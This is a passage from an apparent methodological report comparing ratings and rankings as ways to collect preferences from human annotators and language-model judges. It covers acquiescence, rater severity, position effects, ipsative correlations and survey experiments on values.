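Centring doesn't fix several other problems. If a lenient annotator would add two points to judgments of 5, 6 and 7 on a 7-point scale, all three ratings are capped at 7 and centring can't recover the differences. Centring also discards the overall level, turning identical ratings into zeros, so someone who thought every answer was dreadful looks the same as someone who thought they were all excellent. It can't help when annotators interpret the question differently, either. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative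 and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

#### Rater models and their limits

Essay markers have the same problem, and researchers in educational testing have developed a more flexible remedy, the many-facet Rasch model. For each step up the scale, such as from 5 to 6, it estimates the odds that a rater will give the higher score:

log(odds of the higher score) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

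In this model, each answer has a quality, each criterion a difficulty and each rater a severity. Each step up the scale also has a threshold, which measures how hard that step is to reach. If one rater's severity is 0.5 higher than another's, the odds of giving the higher of two adjacent scores are about 39% lower at every step. The steps can differ in size, and the model can include separate thresholds for each rater, which serve roughly the same purpose as b. The model can distinguish a harsh rater from a poor answer only if the raters' assignments overlap enough.

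Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. At least three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favored the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, the AI model T5 scored higher than every model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two of those models scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

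The evidence that raters differ in style is stronger than the evidence for the corrected ranking of sources. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount, which makes it surprising that correcting for severity changed the order so much. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not get a joint model to work and fitted a separate one to each source, so part of the change may come from differences in the zero point of each model's scale. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

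#### Culture and education

Response styles can also differ between groups. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and that American students used the ends of the scale most. The differences were too small to change how the groups compared on average. They could still matter to a developer who pools ratings from several countries, because annotators who use the ends of the scale shift the average more.

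The evidence on education mostly concerns satisficing. In the studies that Krosnick reviewed, respondents with less education or weaker cognitive skills gave more identical ratings and agreed more readily with statements. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators' demographic, political or psychological traits predicted who rated similar requests inconsistently in the PluriHarms data. The traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. This is compatible with Krosnick's findings, because an annotator who satisfices by giving every request an 80 is still consistent. With only 100 annotators, the test could also have missed small effects. Still, it gives developers little reason to think they can avoid unreliable ratings by screening for education or background.

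### Acquiescence

Ratings that ask for agreement with a statement are also subject to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10%, based on several kinds of experiment.

Many studies of acquiescence used reversed statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Another eight studies instead offered some people a choice between two opposing views. On average, 14% more people endorsed a view when it was presented as a statement to agree with than as one of two options.

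The gap between 22% double agreement and 10% double disagreement is especially useful evidence of acquiescence, because random answering should produce about as much of one as the other. Krosnick also cites an average correlation of −0.22 between opposite statements across more than 40 studies, where a strongly negative one would be expected. That is weaker evidence of acquiescence, since careless answers of any kind move a correlation towards zero.

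#### Why people agree

Psychologists have mostly explained acquiescence by personality, reasoning that agreeable people are also more likely to agree with survey statements. The tendency is fairly stable over short periods, with a correlation of about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, but the correlation falls to 0.35 over four years. Personality should also make someone acquiesce to every kind of question, but when people answered two sets of agree/disagree questions on different subjects in one sitting, their tendencies to agree correlated at only 0.34. These tendencies were more alike on questions that came close together, which suggests that acquiescence may be partly a passing mood.

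Sociologists have suggested that respondents defer to interviewers and researchers of higher social status. Some studies find more acquiescence among people of lower status, but just as many do not.

Krosnick prefers to explain acquiescence by satisficing. People who consider a statement usually look first for reasons to agree, so those who stop early tend to agree. Strong satisficers may agree without considering the statement at all, because agreeing seems polite. Consistent with this explanation, acquiescence increases when questions are hard and when people are tired, and it is more common on the telephone than face to face. But the theory also implies that people acquiesce more on topics they care little about, and the studies didn't find that. Krosnick is judging his own theory here, though the evidence for it is broader than for either rival explanation.

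#### Which annotation tasks are exposed

Asking annotators a yes-or-no question about whether a request is harmful invites acquiescence. Suppose 45 of 100 annotators would call a request harmful after careful thought. If acquiescence adds ten more, 55 say yes and the majority changes. Asking whether the request is safe would push the result the other way. The ten-point figure comes from surveys, many of them conducted by an interviewer, so the effect could be larger or smaller for annotators working on a screen.

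| Question | Exposed to acquiescence? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Is this request harmful, yes or no? | Yes, towards "harmful" | How harmful is it, from "not at all" to "extremely"? |
| Do you agree that an assistant should always be frank? | Yes, towards the principle | When frankness would hurt, should it be blunt or gentle? |
| Does the answer acknowledge the user's feelings, yes or no? | Yes, towards giving credit | How well does it acknowledge them? |
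| How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | No | |
| Which answer is better, A or B? | No | |

The third question is typical of a checklist rubric. Acquiescence on such questions would give answers undeserved credit, which would add up over many criteria.

One remedy for acquiescence is to ask about both a statement and its reversal. Suppose 62% of annotators agree that a request is harmful and 48% of a similar group agree that it is harmless. The second result implies that 52% find it harmful, and averaging the two gives 57%. Averaging cancels out acquiescence if it affects both wordings equally. This corrects the group result but not individual scores, because someone who agrees with both statements gets the same middle score as someone with a moderate view. Reversed statements also help identify people who give every question the same answer, since they contradict themselves.

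It is simpler to name the quality and ask how much of it there is, as the alternatives in the first and third rows do. The annotator then has no statement to agree with. Krosnick adds that labeling every point of a scale with words makes ratings more reliable and valid, especially when the labels divide the scale into roughly equal steps. An annotator can still use such a scale leniently or give everything the same rating.

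### Language models as raters

Many developers now ask language models these questions instead of people. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) applies satisficing theory to these models on the grounds that they too can give an acceptable answer without engaging deeply with the question. The theory describes the models' answers better than it explains their causes, because a model that receives each item as a separate request cannot get tired from answering earlier ones.

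Human acquiescence does not carry over neatly to language models either. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 the same questions about texts from legal documents, wording each question in several ways. A neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

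In English, all five models were biased against answering "yes". GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option, such as "void", for 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions. When the question named only the first option and asked for a yes or no, it answered "no" 2,145 times. Across the five models, this change of wording increased answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

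The questions about disagreement make that conclusion doubtful. If a model thinks a clause is valid, it should answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 neutral questions, so it should have answered "no" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun counted this as an increase because he compared it with the 1,265 times the model had chosen the second option. All five models answered "no" less often than consistency required. The English results fit a tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains, which would be the opposite of acquiescence. The baseline may also be off, because the neutral question always listed the same option first and the models could have favoured it for that reason.

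Newer results suggest that some models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences with known answers. One prompt stated that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it was true that Savir would probably be there. Each model's score was its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. A model that always answered yes would score 1, and one that always answered no would score −1. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 0.84 and a small Gemma 4 model scored −0.66. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and −0.25.

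Small changes in wording had large effects. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of questions that used words such as "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5% of the same questions when they used "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of those answers may reflect an ambiguous question more than a bias. Hasan and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' written reasoning where they could, and models that reason first might do better. A developer who uses a model as a judge can measure its bias towards yes or no by asking each question in both directions.

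Replacing yes-or-no answers with a numerical scale brings back the problems of ratings. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), language models scored texts for toxicity on scales with different numbering. On continuous scales, 47% to 52% of texts fell in the high category when the numbers ran from negative to positive, compared with 12% to 22% when there were no negative numbers. The scores also clustered on whole numbers and on the midpoint. Human respondents react to a scale's numbering too, so the numbering needs testing with model judges as well.

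Models also differ from people in severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments using ten questions designed to measure hate speech with human raters. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models more reluctant to do so, although the change was statistically significant for only the four least capable.

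The same study shows why agreement between raters is a poor test of a scale. On a working scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds came out of order, which means at least one of the five answers was never the most likely choice for any comment. Yet the models agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.758 on the violence question, where 1 is perfect agreement. The dataset's creators had already found the same problem in human ratings on the genocide question, and had merged its five answers into two.

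## What rankings and pairwise choices impose

Ranking avoids several of these problems. An annotator who has to put answers A, B and C in order can't give all three a 6, and isn't asked to agree with a statement. Leniency and a preference for the ends of the scale also have no effect, because neither changes the order. But the annotator has to separate answers that may seem equally good, and may favour whichever is shown first. Rankings also don't show how good any answer is, and they can make values look opposed when they aren't.

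### Forced distinctions

An annotator who cares equally about honesty and kindness can rate both 6, but in a ranking one of them has to come first. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, uses a simple model of what happens then. A person chooses honesty over kindness when:

importance of honesty + error > importance of kindness + error

A person's judgment of each value's importance includes a random error that changes each time they answer. If honesty has an importance of 6 and kindness 3, errors of ordinary size seldom change the choice. If both have an importance of 6, the errors alone decide it. A recorded choice of honesty over kindness looks the same in both cases. Some people value the two equally because they feel torn between principles they care about, and others because they see no difference worth caring about.

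Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) objected in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values* that such choices may be arbitrary. They had participants rank and rate 42 values and give their views on 30 controversial issues and 74 kinds of behaviour. They then tested 36 expected links, such as one between valuing honesty and condemning dishonest acts. Ratings predicted these views better than rankings did overall, and tended to do so even among participants who had given many values the same rating. If those participants had tied values only out of laziness, making them choose should have improved the predictions. The test put rankings at a disadvantage, though, because putting 42 values in order means settling 861 pairs.

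Defenders of ranking, following Rokeach, argue that values matter only when they conflict. In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin add that people may give equal ratings to avoid a difficult choice.

Rokeach's argument applies better to a choice between two answers than to abstract values. Someone who values honesty and kindness equally may want a gentle answer about a friend's novel and a blunt one about a risky contract. Ranking the two values would turn the priority that fits one of those cases into a general rule.

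Wang and colleagues did not let annotators call two AI answers equally good, hoping they would look harder for small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators' combined verdict still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that choices capture distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

Their counting method makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar votes. Suppose every annotator saw no difference and marked one answer "slightly better" at random. With three annotators, all three would agree 25% of the time. With four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Chance could therefore account for much of the 45.5%.

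### Cycles in people's choices

If people hold their values in an order, their choices between pairs should be transitive. Someone who puts freedom above equality, and equality above social order, should also put freedom above social order. If they put social order above freedom, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking can represent them all.

Jacoby looked for cycles in a survey of 1,000 American adults in October 2006. Respondents saw every possible set of three from five values (freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order) and picked the most and least important in each set. Every pair of values appeared in three sets, so Jacoby could check whether a person chose the same way each time and take the majority as that person's choice.

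Of the 812 people who finished the task, 83.5% chose the same way all three times on at least five of the ten pairs. Someone answering at random would do so on 2.5 pairs on average. For 70% of people, the majority choices were fully transitive, meaning they contained no cycles. In a similar survey in 2005, 88% were fully transitive. Random choices between five values would be transitive about 12% of the time, or somewhat more often in Jacoby's design, because the picks within each set of three always form an order. Most people therefore seem to have a rough order for these values. Annotators usually see each pair only once, so their choices may be less consistent than these majorities.

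In November, 652 of the respondents ranked the same five values. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70, the result if the top value drops to third place and the others keep their order. The correlation was at least 0.9 for 29% of people but negative for 12%, and six people nearly reversed their order.

Jacoby concludes that a simple ranking represents most people's choices well. The rankings also explained more of the variation in party identification than the pairwise choices did (34.5% versus 22.6%). But people did the two tasks a few weeks apart, and nobody repeated either one, so the study can't show how much of the mismatch came from the format rather than from people answering differently on another day. Both tasks also required comparisons, so their agreement doesn't show whether ratings would have done worse.

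### Position on the page

People also tend to favour options that come early in a list. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed about two-thirds of respondents a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were most desirable. The rest saw the list in reverse order.

| Quality | Place in the usual list | Chosen by, usual order | Chosen by, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
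| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Honesty came top in both versions, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh. The order of the list made almost no difference to which qualities people called least important, perhaps because by then they already knew the list and it was three items shorter.

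Psychologists call this a primacy effect, and satisficing can explain it. A person reading down a list may settle for the first acceptable options, and tends to think more about the early ones. The effect was stronger among respondents with less education and smaller vocabularies, as satisficing theory would predict. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the theory predicts that people will favor later options, because they have the most time to think about the last one. Moors and colleagues found a primacy effect when people ranked aspects of a job, but not when they rated them.

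#### Choosing between two AI answers

The effect of position seems much smaller when people compare two AI answers. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Position may not explain any of that gap, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The helpfulness ratings also favored the second answer, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits that explanation, although position could have affected the ratings too.

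*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) provides a cleaner test because the answers appeared in random order. People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three language models that judged the same data chose the second answer more often than the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

An even split could still hide a position effect if some annotators favour the first answer and others the second. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in several languages, checked for this by repeating 10% of comparisons with the answers swapped. Annotators made the same choice over 90% of the time on average, so position can't have decided many of their choices.

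Position may matter more when one option is easier to select. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one, and pressing Shift and Tab together accepts the bottom one. Users took a median of seven seconds to choose, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that users considered both suggestions.

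*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) is more cautious with the same data, keeping only the votes for the second suggestion because a user may accept the first without reading the other. The second suggestion then wins every remaining pair, so an AI judge that always picked it would appear to agree perfectly with the programmers unless the researchers shuffled the order within each pair again.

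#### What random order leaves behind

The standard remedy for order effects is to show the options in random order, so that no option benefits from its position more often than another. Vriens, Moors and colleagues, in *Controlling for response order effects in ranking items*, point out that researchers then can't tell how much difference the order made. Recording the order each person saw would help with that.

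Randomizing the order of the answers spreads careless responses evenly over the options but doesn't remove them. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer B to A, but one annotator in five always clicks the answer on the left. If B appears on the left half the time, it wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%, of the comparisons. B still wins, but the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, so the preference looks weaker than it is.

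In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, Atsusaka and Kim (2025) estimated how common such responses are. They asked 1,082 Americans to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. The items appeared in random order, yet 8.8% of respondents ranked them in exactly the order displayed, about twice the 4.2% expected if nobody had answered carelessly.

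The same respondents also answered an anchor question, which has a known correct answer. They had to order a household, a neighbourhood, a city and a state from smallest to largest, and 69.7% got it right. Someone ordering four items at random is right once in 24 tries, or 4.2% of the time, so the share who were really answering the question is:

(0.697 − 0.042) / (1 − 0.042) = 0.684

By this estimate, the other 31.6% answered at random. Atsusaka and Kim assumed that the same share answered the identity question at random and removed the influence of those answers. The average rank of political party moved from 3.00 to 3.27 and that of gender from 1.95 to 1.64, both further from 2.5, the average that random rankings produce.

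The 31.6% estimate is probably too high. On the anchor question, 117 people gave exactly the reverse of the correct order, which suggests that many of them understood the items but started from the wrong end. Atsusaka and Kim's method allows for more than one correct answer, and counting the reversed order as correct lowers the estimate to about 21%. Anyone who made the same mistake on the identity question would have distorted the results more than a random respondent, since their ranking would be the reverse of the one they meant to give.

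### The better of two bad answers

Suppose a user with chest pain asks an assistant whether to see a doctor. Both candidate answers advise waiting until Monday, but one is more polite. An annotator who has to choose will probably pick the polite one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. That ordering is correct, but the pair doesn't teach the reward model to score either answer below sound advice. For that, the developer needs another pair in which an annotator preferred sound advice to an answer that advised waiting.

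Annotators in the *PARIKSHA* study could declare a tie, but when both answers contained invented information, they still picked a winner in 53% of comparisons. The language model judge picked one in 87%. Some of those choices may have been sensible, because one false answer can be worse than another.

Comparisons can also hide how often people reject every option. A programmer who dislikes both suggestions in Copilot Arena keeps typing and casts no vote. A model whose suggestions people mostly ignore could therefore do well on the leaderboard by winning the few comparisons that end in a vote.

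### Fixed totals and false conflicts

Rankings hide differences in level between people as well as between answers. Suppose one annotator rates the importance of honesty, kindness and caution 7, 6 and 5, while another rates them 3, 2 and 1. Both produce the same ranking. From the ranking alone, we can't tell whether it has usefully removed a difference in rating style, because the second annotator is just harsher, or hidden the fact that this person cares less about all three.

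If first place scores 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1, each person's scores add up to 6. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative. *The Measurement of Values for Children* explains that anyone who knows all but one of a person's scores can work out the last. A person can move one value up only by moving another down, so the scores tend to correlate negatively whatever people think of the values.

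#### How large the negative correlation is

Suppose people rank k values, and the scores for each value have the same variance, v, across people. Let c be the average covariance between two values, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. The variance of a total equals the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions. Since everyone has the same total, its variance is zero:

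kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

This gives c = −v/(k − 1). Dividing by v turns the covariance into a correlation:

average correlation = −1/(k − 1)

The average correlation between ranked values is −0.5 for three values and −0.08 for thirteen. With three values of equal variance, each correlation has to be exactly −0.5, so the correlations contain no information about people's values. Annotators who ranked honesty, kindness and caution at random would produce the same correlations, apart from sampling error.

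A correlation of −0.5 between honesty and kindness in the rankings doesn't show that people who value one care less about the other. Of the two annotators above, the one who gave honesty the higher rating also gave kindness the higher rating. With more than three values, individual correlations can vary, and a researcher should compare them with −1/(k − 1) instead of zero.

Centring ratings to correct for lenient raters causes the same problem, as Moors and colleagues note. It makes each rater's scores add up to zero, which itself creates negative correlations.

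#### Obedience against independence

*The Measurement of Values for Children* shows how this can affect conclusions, using the 1980 General Social Survey, in which some parents ranked the 13 qualities and others rated them. The paper applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying values that could explain people's answers to many items. Each item gets a weight showing how it relates to the underlying value. When scores have a fixed total, the weights must add up to zero, so some qualities will always appear opposed to others.

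In the rankings, obedience and good manners fell at the opposite end from sound judgment and curiosity, but the fixed total of the ranks ensures that some qualities will look opposed. In the ratings, the same qualities formed two groups with a positive correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated obedience and manners higher also tended to rate judgment and curiosity higher. That correlation is also suspect, because parents who rate everything highly would produce it even if they saw the two groups as conflicting. The grouping itself probably reflects something real, since the fixed total doesn't determine which qualities look opposed.

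Ordinary factor analysis also assumes that the errors in different items are unrelated. In a ranking, putting one item too high pushes another too low, so the researchers had to use a version of the method designed for ipsative data.

#### What Thurstonian models recover

Statistical models can recover some of the lost information if each person makes enough choices. They build on psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 proposal that each option has a hidden appeal that varies a little from moment to moment, and that people choose whichever option appeals most at the time. In a Thurstonian model of a values questionnaire, a statement's appeal depends on how strongly the person holds the value behind it and how closely the statement expresses that value.

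Suppose a statement about honesty has a strength of 1 and one about kindness has a strength of 0.5. For someone who scores +2 on both values, well above average, the statements' appeals (strength times score) are 2 and 1, so that person will usually choose the honesty statement. For someone who scores −2 on both, the appeals are −2 and −1, so that person will usually choose the kindness statement. The choice is therefore evidence of the person's level on both values. If the statements had equal strength, they would appeal equally to each of these people, and the choice would provide no evidence of level.

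From many such choices, the model can estimate how strongly each person holds each value compared with other people. It can also estimate correlations between values without the fixed total forcing them down. A single ranking of honesty, kindness and caution isn't enough for this, because raising the appeal of all three by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The estimated levels are relative to the average person, so a developer can't use them to judge whether an answer is good enough to send.

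## Whether ratings and rankings reveal the same values: the survey experiments

If people really hold a value, its correlations with their other values, their schooling and their politics should be the same whether they rate it or rank it. Survey researchers call this the form-resistant correlation hypothesis. An experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large interview study of American adults, tested it.

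### Thirteen qualities in a child

The researchers randomly divided respondents into three groups, and interviewers showed each respondent a card listing 13 qualities a child might have. Two groups picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. These two groups differed only in whether their card referred to the child as "he" or "a child", which hardly affected the results. The third group rated each quality on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not at all important". *The Measurement of Values for Children* compares the 655 parents who ranked every quality with the 318 who rated every quality.

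| Quality | Place by average rank | Place by average rating | Among the three most desirable | "Extremely important" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1st | 1st | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 2nd | 2nd | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 3rd | 3rd | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Good student | 10th | 12th | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 11th | 9th | 16.9% | 27.0% |
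| Acts as a boy or girl should | 13th | 13th | 3.4% | 24.8% |

The two average orders had a correlation of 0.966, where 1 would mean they were identical, and no quality moved more than two places. But the ratings were close together, with all 13 averages between 3.7 and 4.6 out of 5, and the typical parent rated several qualities as extremely important.

Earlier studies of Rokeach's list of values had also found that rating and ranking gave similar average orders. The two orders matched less closely for individuals, mainly because people who rate can give several values the same score.

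Matching averages also don't show which values go together. Suppose one parent rates obedience 5 and curiosity 4, while another rates obedience 3 and curiosity 2. The averages are 4 for obedience and 3 for curiosity, and the first parent rates both values higher than the second does. If the two curiosity ratings were swapped, the averages would stay the same, but the parent who rated obedience higher would rate curiosity lower.

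Conformity (obedience and good manners) and self-direction (judgment and curiosity) were opposed in the rankings but rose together in the ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that the two formats give similar results for the order of a population's values but not for their underlying structure.

#### Predicting values from background

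The researchers then asked which format gave values that better fit what they knew about the parents. The sociologist Melvin Kohn had argued that working-class parents stress conformity and middle-class parents stress self-direction. To test this with the ratings, the researchers took a weighted difference between the self-direction and conformity scores. They used each parent's occupation, education, income, race and religion to predict both this difference and the single scale they had found in the rankings.

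These background variables explained 44% of the variation in the rankings but only 27% in the ratings. Education was the strongest predictor in both formats, with an effect of 0.50 in the rankings and 0.37 in the ratings. In the rankings, Protestants and Catholics valued self-direction less than other parents, as in earlier research. In the ratings, they valued it more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper concluded that it would be difficult to reject rankings in favour of ratings.

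This test gave rankings an advantage, because the earlier studies that established these predictors had all used rankings. The order of the list may have helped too. Good manners came first, while responsibility, consideration and curiosity came near the end. If less educated parents were more likely to pick from the top of the card, as respondents were in the 1984 survey, they would have seemed to value conformity more than they did. The single scale also fitted the rankings poorly, scoring 0.66 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, while the two-factor model of the ratings scored 0.91. Because the models differed, it is hard to attribute the whole gap between 44% and 27% to the format.

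### Two correlations from one set of ratings

*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) reanalysed the ratings and found a correlation of −0.12 between self-direction and conformity, not 0.68. The reanalysis included all 468 adults in the rating group instead of only parents, but the more important change was adding a third factor to the model for each person's general tendency to rate everything high or low. This method factor affected all 13 qualities equally and was unrelated to either value.

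A simplified calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each value varies by the same amount across people, and let V be the variance of the general tendency divided by the variance of a value. If r is the correlation between the values themselves, the correlation between the two groups of ratings is:

observed correlation = (V + r) / (V + 1)

If r is −0.12 and V is 2.5, the observed correlation is 2.38 / 3.5, or 0.68. A weak negative correlation between two values can therefore appear as a strong positive one if people differ much more in how highly they rate everything than in which qualities they favour.

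Which figure is better depends on what the general tendency represents. If it is only a habit of using the top of the scale, −0.12 is the better estimate. But some parents may care more than others about every aspect of how children turn out, and the method factor would remove that difference as if it were a distortion. Both models can describe the same ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which interpretation is right.

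#### The direction of the education effects

*Satisficing* reports that education had an effect of 0.48 on conformity and −0.15 on self-direction. Taken literally, this means that more educated people valued conformity more and self-direction less, the opposite of what the rankings showed. Yet elsewhere the paper describes the link between education and conformity as negative, "as expected".

The most likely explanation is that high scores on the factors mean low importance. After the researchers dropped many of the people who gave similar ratings, education had an effect of 0.33 on the method factor. They interpreted this as educated people rating everything lower, which only makes sense if a higher score means a lower rating. Reversing the signs gives education effects of −0.48 on conformity and 0.15 on self-direction, in line with the rankings. The correlation of −0.12 between the two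 values stays the same because both change sign.

### Dropping people who gave similar ratings

Krosnick and Alwin suspected that satisficing was hiding a stronger conflict between the values. They first dropped the 9.8% of respondents who had given all 13 qualities the same rating, then those who had given 12 the same rating, and so on. The education effects below have the corrected sign.

| People dropped | Share of sample dropped | Correlation between the values | Effect of education on self-direction |
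|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| All 13 ratings the same | 9.8% | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| At least 12 the same | 15.4% | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| At least 11 the same | 20.7% | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| At least 10 the same | 29.7% | −0.35 | 0.28 |
| At least 9 the same | 42.1% | −0.43 | 0.31 |
| At least 8 the same | More than 42.1% | −0.47 | 0.35 |

*A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* reports that the ratings resembled the rankings more closely as the researchers dropped more people. The researchers took this as a sign that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

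Dropping the clearest satisficers, who gave all 13 qualities the same rating, moved the correlation only from −0.121 to −0.123, perhaps because the method factor had already accounted for them. Almost all of the shift to −0.47 came from dropping people who had distinguished between at least some qualities. For example, someone who rates three qualities extremely important, eight very important and two fairly important has given eight identical ratings but has still sorted the list into three levels. The education effect is better evidence for satisficing, since its largest single increase came from dropping the people with 13 identical ratings.

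#### Error or selection

Dropping people who give similar ratings can make two values appear to conflict, even if everyone answered carefully. Suppose 80 parents rate obedience and curiosity: 20 rate both high, 20 rate both low, 20 rate only obedience high and 20 rate only curiosity high. The correlation is zero. If a researcher drops half of the parents who rated the two qualities alike, 20 of them remain, along with the 40 who rated them differently, and the correlation falls to −0.33. It becomes negative because the researcher's selection leaves too many parents who favour one quality over the other.

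Krosnick and Alwin considered a different objection, that dropping people had artificially strengthened the correlations by increasing the variation in the values. They found that the variation had stayed about the same. But it also stays the same in the example with 80 parents, so their check can't rule out selection.

There is some evidence that the people Krosnick and Alwin dropped had made less effort. The average variance of a person's ratings rose from 0.32 among people who had not finished high school to 0.63 among college graduates. But Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to distinguish more between the qualities than people without children, since the subject matters more to parents, and they did not find this. On one measure, the chance that two random ratings from the same person would differ, parents scored 0.43 and non-parents 0.48. Raising children may have persuaded some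 parents that most of the qualities are important.

Hino and Imai (2008), in *Ranking vs. Rating*, kept such respondents because some may have given equal ratings after careful thought. The reanalysis shows that the ratings of people who distinguish sharply between values look like rankings, but not that the others would have revealed the same conflict if they had tried harder. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the same people in both formats.

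### The same people, two months apart

Moors and colleagues compared ratings and rankings in 2012 by asking 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel to judge 17 aspects of a job. Raters used a five-point scale, while rankers chose the three most important aspects in order, then the least important. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four sequences of formats, with at least two months between the two questionnaires.

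Their statistical models sorted people into groups with similar priorities. Both formats produced an intrinsic group, which favoured interesting work that uses one's abilities, and an extrinsic group, which favoured things like pay, job security and good hours. The rankings produced one more group, centred on social values. The ratings produced two more: one that emphasised fair treatment and contact with people, and one that barely distinguished between the 17 aspects.

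The model first removed each person's overall level from the ratings, so that only relative preferences counted. The table gives the share of each main group that was in the same group two months later, calculated from the percentages that Moors and colleagues report.

| Sequence | People | Intrinsic both times | Extrinsic both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, then ranked | 1,675 | 79% | 90% |
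| Rated, then ranked | 1,104 | 71% | 71% |
| Rated, then rated | 1,678 | 62% | 80% |
| Ranked, then rated | 1,035 | 48% | 63% |

People who finish with a rating can fall into four groups instead of three, so comparing the top row with the bottom one would be misleading. It is fairer to compare sequences that end in the same format. In those comparisons, changing format reduced the share of people who stayed in their group by 8 to 19 percentage points. But 10% to 38% of people left their group even when the format stayed the same. If a study had asked each person only once in each format, all of this movement would have looked like an effect of the format.

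People who changed groups seldom moved between the intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Among those who were in one of these two groups both times, 92% of people who ranked twice stayed in the same one, as did 92% of those who changed format, in either order, and 97% of those who rated twice. Most changes involved the other groups. For example, 16% of everyone who ranked and then rated moved from the intrinsic group to the one that emphasised people and fair treatment, which has no exact counterpart in the rankings.

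Rankings were more stable overall. Of the people who ranked twice, the model put 86% in the same group both times, compared with 63% of those who rated twice. Chance would have given 35% and 28%, so the smaller number of groups for rankings explains only part of the difference. These estimates correct for errors in sorting people into groups, so individual answers probably varied more.

Moors and colleagues conclude that ratings and rankings are more alike than researchers had assumed. Their results support this for relative preferences, the only kind they compared. Their method removed each person's overall rating level, which is the main information that ratings capture and rankings don't.

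Pay's position still differed between the two formats. In the first wave, pay came first out of 17 in the extrinsic group's rankings but fifth in its ratings, and third in the intrinsic group's rankings but tenth in its ratings. Moors and colleagues speculate that people find it acceptable to list pay among their top three reasons for working, but hesitate to rate it above everything else. The close match between the two formats' average orders in the 1980 survey therefore does not hold for every list of values.

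#### Where the non-differentiators went

In the Dutch study, 13% of those who rated first fell into the group that barely distinguished between job aspects. When these people ranked the aspects two months later, about 29% fell into the intrinsic group, 45% into the extrinsic group and 27% into the social group. These shares were close to those for everyone who rated first, which were 31%, 44% and 25%.

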